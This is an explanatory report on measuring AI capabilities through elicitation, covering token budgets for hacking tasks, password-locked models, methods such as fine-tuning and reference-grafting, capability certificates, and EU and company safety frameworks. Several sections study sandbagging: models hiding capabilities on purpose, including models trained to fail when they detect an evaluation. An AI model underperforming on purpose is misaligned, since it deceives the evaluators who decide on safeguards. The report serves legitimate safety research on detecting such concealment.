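Token budgets matter most for long tasks, because a fixed cap cuts those off first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that the two grow roughly in proportion. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that frontier models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

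Larger budgets are still affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 per run at a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs at each of the 71 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking suite would cost about $3,550 per model. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the last. Newer models improved more with larger budgets than older ones did, so a fixed budget may miss more of what each new generation can do.

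Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as a larger budget lets more runs succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an attacker who wants to save money. The success rate may still be rising at that point, so a wealthier attacker could succeed more often by spending more.

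Evidence also suggests that some existing scores are close to what other methods would get. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models, and found that the specialised scaffolds did no better with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. Those plateaus are hard to reconcile with AISI's rising curves unless the plateaus depend heavily on the tasks and on how the model uses its tokens.

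### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models or tasks. Its teams use a structured protocol, in the form of a checklist, to make their experiments reproducible and comparable.

Under the checklist, researchers designing an experiment should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test answers out of the development data and allow for differences between the tasks used to develop a strategy and those used to test it. They should report results in a standard format and include negative ones. Reporting negative results saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments and preserves the count of abandoned strategies needed for a statistical correction.

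For the rest of the checklist, researchers look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The original CyberSecEval 2 prompt would have done badly on these points because it ruled out written reasoning and provided no tools. A team that follows the checklist can avoid such known mistakes, but it can still miss a technique that nobody has thought of. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the protocol as evolving norms and has set up a working group to develop them.

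AISI also varies its elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Testing a model at several of these levels gives a lower bound on its capability at each one.

### Measuring the gap with locked models

Training can raise a score too. Wei and colleagues' hacking agent improved after training on its own solutions, but the experiment could not reveal how much ability was left to find. A locked model can, because it performs well when the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker model when it does not. Researchers try to elicit the hidden ability without typing the password. If a is the model's score while locked, c its score with the password and e its score after elicitation, the share of the hidden ability recovered is

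(e − a) / (c − a).

For example, if a model scores 10% while locked and 90% with the password, an elicitation method that raises the locked score to 50% has recovered half of the gap.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on models with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

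Fine-tuning on a single high-quality solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training worked poorly, however, when the examples came from outside the subjects on which the model had been locked.

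The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the example solutions came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities. An evaluator faces the same problem with any model that may be better at a task than the people or systems available to demonstrate it.

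Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the model without good examples. The model generated its own solutions, a judge marked them right or wrong, and the model trained on the best ones. One version used 32,000 solutions, generated in 50 rounds of 640. The method recovered most of the ability on the two code tasks, but it worked much less well on mathematics when almost none of the locked model's attempts were correct. This kind of training can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes produces.

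### Changing activations instead of weights

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that only fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability to write code. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activations while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that steering failed on both programming and multiple-choice questions.

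Le and colleagues found that a different way of changing the activations works. Their method, reference-grafting, has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations on about 40 questions, each asked with and without the password.
2. In each layer, subtract the average activations without the password from those with it. The result is a direction along which the locked and unlocked states differ.
3. Choose the five layers where a change along this direction does most to make the locked model's answers match its unlocked ones.
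4. Ask new questions without the password. In those five layers, replace the activation's position along the direction with the average position recorded with the password.

The method leaves the weights unchanged and needs no correct answers. As few as two to five pairs of recordings were enough on the two models where Le and colleagues tested this. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap across the same eleven models, and adding random noise to the model recovered at most 3%. Grafting gave these results:

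| Test | Share of the gap recovered by grafting |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, 11 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 94% to 101% |
| Programming, three models specialised in code | 92% to 105% |
| Programming, one general-purpose model | 39% |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions, with recordings from school science questions | about 90% |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions, with recordings made without the password | about 28% |
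| Models with an added defence called circuit breaking | −11% |

The first result depends on recordings of the model working at full ability, which an evaluator of a suspicious model lacks. Without the password, elicitation recovers only about 28% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. For a model that scores 10% while locked and 90% with the password, that would raise the score to only 32%. The recordings also have to come from a model with the same kind of concealment. Recordings from a model merely instructed to fail recovered roughly none of the hidden ability in a model trained to fail.

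Circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations each time the model computes without the password. In Le and colleagues' tests, grafting failed against it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The models still had the ability, since they did almost as well as before when given the password. On a similar model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but 35% when they let it write freely and required coherent text.

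Some recovery rates are above 100%. Part of the excess may be noise, but the score with the password comes from only one elicitation strategy, and fine-tuning might raise that score further. So even for a locked model, the "true" level is a lower bound on the capability function.

### When the same method succeeds and fails

Other researchers can get very different results from the same elicitation method. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The models' accuracy was only 18–39% after fine-tuning, but 51% and 58% with five worked examples in the prompt. The researchers' own method, which finds the parts of the model whose connections weaken most during concealment and trains small replacements for them,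 reached about 52% on both.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Le and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning. The results may differ because Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from a general-knowledge test, while the locked subject was hazardous knowledge. That would fit with what Greenblatt and colleagues found, which is that examples from outside the locked subjects work poorly.

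The ranking of methods also changed from model to model. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to answer incorrectly and then tried to overcome the instruction. Five examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73%, but lowered that of Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 64% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points. An evaluator who tried only one method, or trained the model only once, could have got a lower bound far below what another attempt would have given.

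### Whether locked models are too easy

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms on purpose. The locked models' behaviour depends on a simple password, whereas a real model's could depend on its context in far more complicated ways. The locked models had also recently practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. Finally, training could reinforce their weak but real attempts at each task, which it could not do with a model that made no attempt.

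Some experiments support this worry. Most of these models acquired the lock late, through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues compared such models with very small ones locked from the start of training, which needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, though the number was still small. Le and colleagues also produced concealment without a password, by rewarding a model for failing whenever it detected signs of an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the answer was a single letter, but when the model wrote out its answers, no graft that left the text fluent worked on three of the four versions.

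High recovery rates are therefore weak evidence about a new model. Suppose an evaluator treats Le and colleagues' eleven password-locked models as a random sample of all models that might have hidden capabilities. From eleven successes in eleven trials, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the method works on at least 76% of such models. Even this overstates the evidence, because the same team locked all eleven models in much the same way.

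Adding noise recovered almost nothing from models that certainly had the ability, so failing to find an ability this way is poor evidence that it is missing. The same is true of training on a weaker model's solutions. If real concealment is harder to undo than a password, as the objection supposes, there is even less reason to rely on these methods.

A failure shows that a method can miss an ability that is present, but it still counts only against that implementation of the method. Steering failed in *The Elicitation Game* and worked once Le and colleagues changed the operation and the choice of layers. A lock designed to resist elicitation, such as circuit breaking, may also be harder to undo than anything that arises in ordinary training.

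### What a flat curve is evidence for

A curve of score against budget usually shows how one strategy performs as one resource increases. If the curve goes flat, more of that resource would probably help that strategy little. The lower bound may then be close to the best that strategy can do, but a different strategy could do much better with the same budget.

On HealthBench, for example, performance was flat from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the 10 million tokens among ten separate runs, the share of questions solved rose from 50% to 78%, counting an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38. The 78% is based on the best of the ten runs, so the budget must include some way of recognising the best answer. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

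The flat part of the HealthBench curve also reflects less testing than it seems to. A checking program ended a run when the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row, and this stopped at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs before they had used up their tokens. The curve carries the score of each ended run forward unchanged, so it gives little evidence of what the models would have done with 10 million tokens and a reason to keep looking.

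Small samples can also make a curve look flat. A gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget means less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each FrontierMath curve is based on only 60 runs, five at each of 12 problems, so one new success would add 1.7 points. The curve can therefore count as flat only if none of the 60 runs first succeeded during that doubling. Even if the runs were independent, zero new successes in 60 runs would be compatible with a true gain of up to 4.9 points per doubling, or about 16 points per tenfold increase.

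In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, METR researcher joelbkr recalls that scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts. METR's staff had expected the models to reach a limit, but with more data the curve kept rising. The score from a single long attempt typically levels off on these tasks. But because the agent can see its score as it works, a simple program can run many shorter attempts and keep the best, so the score continues to rise with more attempts.

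Accuracy may also rise unevenly as an intervention gets stronger. In one experiment, Le and colleagues gradually moved a locked model's activations from the locked position towards the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low for roughly the first 40% of the way, then climbed steeply, with the midpoint of the climb at 61%. An evaluator who increased the intervention's strength step by step and stopped after several steps without improvement would have missed the climb.

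METR (2026) raises another problem with reading a limit off a curve. Scores at successive points in one long run can differ from the scores of separate runs with different budgets, because an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do with a large budget should therefore tell it about that budget. METR also notes that "score at the plateau" is undefined if the curve never flattens.

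A plateau is stronger evidence of a model's true capability when very different strategies level off at about the same score, and when those strategies recover nearly all of the hidden ability in a locked model on similar tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's expected plateau of 0.50 on the buffer overflows would have failed the first check once testers gave the model a debugger.

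## What a certificate must state and which decisions it supports

A certificate must state everything its number depends on, because omitting a detail, such as whether the model had a debugger, can badly mislead anyone who relies on the certificate.

### A complete certificate

This certificate is for an invented model, Heron 2. The task stands in for breaking into a company's network, but it is harmless because the networks and their software exist only in the test.

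| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Heron 2, weights identified by a published fingerprint; random sampling at temperature 1; no safety filters |
| Task distribution | Version 3 of a program that generates networks of five simulated machines, each with one planted flaw; the goal is to read a secret string on the last machine |
| Judge | A program compares the submitted string with the real one, and two reviewers check each accepted run for shortcuts. They accepted none of 200 known failures, so the false-positive rate is at most 1.8% |
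| Strategy | A published prompt and scaffold, with a command line |
| Budget per network | Five fresh attempts of 2 million tokens each, with one submission per attempt |
| Budget for the search | 60 hours of a specialist's time and 3 billion tokens; no training of the model |
| Trials | 100 planned and 100 run; 40 successes; 3 crashes counted as failures |
| Selection rule | The evaluator tried 30 strategies on other networks and froze the best before drawing these 100 |
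| Confidence | 95%, with the 5% risk of error split equally between the trials and the judge |
| Bound | The capability function is at least 29% for this budget and task distribution |
| Expiry | None for these weights. For the hosted service, any change to the weights, routing, safeguards or tools |

With 40 successes in 100 trials, the exact binomial lower limit on the acceptance rate is 30.3%. Correcting for the judge's false positives gives a bound of (0.303 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018) = 0.29.

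If the developer's policy requires safeguards once the success rate on this test reaches 25%, the certificate is enough to trigger them. The next table removes one entry at a time and gives, for each, an unfavourable possibility that a reader could no longer rule out.

| Missing entry | What might be true | Bound that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The public service reroutes a tenth of these runs to a weaker model | 19% for the service |
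| Task distribution | All 100 networks came from the easier half of those the program generates | 14.5% for the full range |
| Judge's error rate | The judge accepts 10% of failures | 23% |
| Budget per network | The reader assumes one attempt, but the model had five | 5.8% for one attempt |
| Trials | "40% success" meant 4 of 10 | 11% |
| Selection rule | The 40 successes were the best of 30 scores on the same networks | 24% |
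| Confidence | The reader needs 99% confidence | 26% |
| Expiry | The company has since replaced the model | None for the new model |

Most of these gaps would lower the bound to under 25% and change the decision. Leaving out the search budget would not change the 29% figure, but a reader might wrongly apply it to an amateur who has no specialist to write the prompt.

If the certificate omits the strategy, the bound may still be correct, but nobody can repeat the test or check whether the prompt already contains most of the solution. A developer with good reason not to publish a working attack can show the strategy to a regulator or an outside evaluator instead. The bound is the only entry that readers could work out from the others.

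### Which decisions a lower bound can settle

| Decision | Is a certified lower bound enough? |
|---|---|
| Apply safeguards | Yes, if the bound is above the danger threshold |
| Keep the weights private | Yes, if the bound is above the threshold for a budget that people who download the weights would have |
| Release the model without safeguards | No, this needs an upper bound below the threshold |
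| Claim that the model adds to what people can already do | Only with an upper bound on the baseline |
| Claim that a new model can do more than an old one | Only with an upper bound on the old one |

Suppose the evaluator of Heron 2 had used a weaker strategy that solved only 20 of the 100 networks. The certified lower bound would have been 11%, which is as valid as 29% but well below the threshold. A developer who took the 11% as clearance would have released the model without the safeguards it should have had.

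If a model is below the threshold, a certificate with 95% confidence will wrongly trigger safeguards at most 5% of the time. The certificate does not limit how often a dangerous model will get a low score.

A low bound can still help decide what protective measures are needed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these measures must at least guard against the capabilities evaluators have demonstrated, and should go further, though nobody can specify exactly how much further.

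### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

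Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are expected to have. The Code also lists what evaluators need, including enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower scores. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

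Companies must report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and scored the results, along with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. This covers much of the Heron 2 certificate. They are not explicitly required to report a confidence level, the number of abandoned strategies or the judge's error rate, although a general requirement that evaluations be reproducible might cover some of these.

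The Code also requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. They must update their report if the model gets more tools or more computing power per task, or if evaluation methods materially improve. An improved method can therefore reopen a decision even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Several provisions nevertheless depend on knowing what a model *can't* do. Companies must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also compare the risk after safeguards with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", a state that no evaluator can confirm. A company can skip independent external evaluation if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light-weight benchmarks. That condition compares two lower bounds, so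 it can't establish which model is more capable.

The Code's main protection against these problems is a *safety margin*, which must account for possible under-elicitation. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. A margin of a few percentage points would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflows.

### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't implement those safeguards in time. Anthropic now recommends the strictest measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them on its own.

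Anthropic's policy prescribes no fixed set of tests. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a risk report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. This approach allows for new elicitation methods, but an outsider can't check the result against a rule fixed in advance.

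The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, pairs its critical capability levels with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

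Companies don't always meet their own standards. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

### Safeguards without proof of the capability

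A developer can also apply safeguards because it cannot rule a capability out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had passed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

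Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that this conclusion was becoming harder to reach and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

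By November 2026, Anthropic had decided that it had met a later version of this threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy's definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

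These precautions shift the burden of proof from showing that a capability is present to showing that it is absent. A certified lower bound is enough to trigger safeguards, but a developer who waits for one is treating every undiscovered capability as absent.

Companies still rely on claims of inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. This judgement of probability can reasonably inform a decision, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what the models can do.

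### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its main evidence was a set of working exploits. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into a single attack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

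This was a sound use of one-sided evidence, because once a model has produced a working exploit for real software, later failures don't change that fact. But the demonstrations were not a full certificate. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but found the conditions and the role of humans unclear. Those details belong under strategy and budget, and they determine who else could get the same results.

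Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit known flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Some benchmark results came from that early version, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

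The index supports comparisons between models, but it does not give a bound for any particular attacker. Some of its benchmarks count success on a single attempt, while others allow 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some of them. On ExploitGym, for example, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws allowed the kind of attack the test required.

The evidence about *finding* flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase might reflect greater spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library that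 other AI tools had already scanned.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. This uncertainty doesn't undermine Anthropic's decision to restrict access, because the exploits were dangerous whether or not an older model could have found the same flaws. But it matters for the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws, which requires an upper bound on what older models could have found with the same budget.

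### How much elicitation is enough

The EU's standard is that elicitation should match the effort of people who might misuse the model, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for the same. They consider exceeding that effort the conservative choice, but probably too costly.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must be *better* than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities if developers are to treat an evaluation that finds none as evidence against misuse. The simple search model for red teams supports this, since equal effort gives evaluators only an even chance of finding the best strategy first. Matching attackers' effort is therefore a reasonable minimum for a lower bound but a weak basis for clearing a model. Shah and colleagues' objection about cost is also serious, because in the same model, reliably finding the best strategy first takes many times the attackers'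 effort.

The necessary effort also depends on what attackers would gain. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that governments may put little effort into eliciting capabilities from a model weaker than their own experts. Governments would have more reason to invest if a model offered new abilities or cheap, large-scale automation.

Matching the effort of human attackers in an evaluation doesn't establish a limit on what a misaligned model could do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

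Once a certified lower bound is above the threshold, more elicitation can't change the decision to apply safeguards, so developers can save that effort. More elicitation is most valuable when the bound is below the threshold and the developer hopes to release the model without safeguards. If ruling out the capability would cost more than the safeguards, the developer can apply them anyway.

### How far testing lags behind capability

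As AI models improve, a threshold based on lower bounds will usually trigger late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. They assume no false positives, so the estimate can't exceed the true level.

The quality of testing can vary along the scale. Let k be the detection rate, which measures how sensitive the tests are per unit of danger. If k is constant, the true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that testing has not yet detected the crossing is

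e^(−k(y − y*)), for y at or above y*.

For illustration, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The true level rises by one unit per time step.

| Testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 throughout | below 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| k = 0.5 throughout | about 8% | 1.5 steps |
| k = 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
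| k = 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 41% | 1.27 steps |

In the last row, the average delay is shorter than with steady testing at k = 0.5, but only because it leaves out the 41% of cases in which nobody ever detects the crossing. Good tests just above the threshold are not enough if evaluators have few tests for higher levels. Bova and colleagues warn that this could happen if competition leaves little time to build harder tests, or if more capable models have a reason to underperform.

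If developers put all their testing effort into the most dangerous levels, they greatly underestimate models until the models have passed the threshold, which leaves little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests of severe dangers with tests near the current estimated level.

Their formula also gives a safety margin. For a 95% chance that the alarm has gone off by the time a model reaches a dangerous level, a developer needs to set the alarm about 3/k units below that level, because e^(−3) is about 5%. If the danger level is 5 and k = 2, the alarm should be at about 3.5. If k = 0.5, the margin is about 6 units, which is more than the distance from zero to the danger level, so no alarm on this scale would be early enough.

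Nobody knows k for real evaluations. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold scaling buffer in its policy, and that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. A buffer also helps only if milder capabilities appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart note that a single improvement, such as a better elicitation method, could produce both at once.
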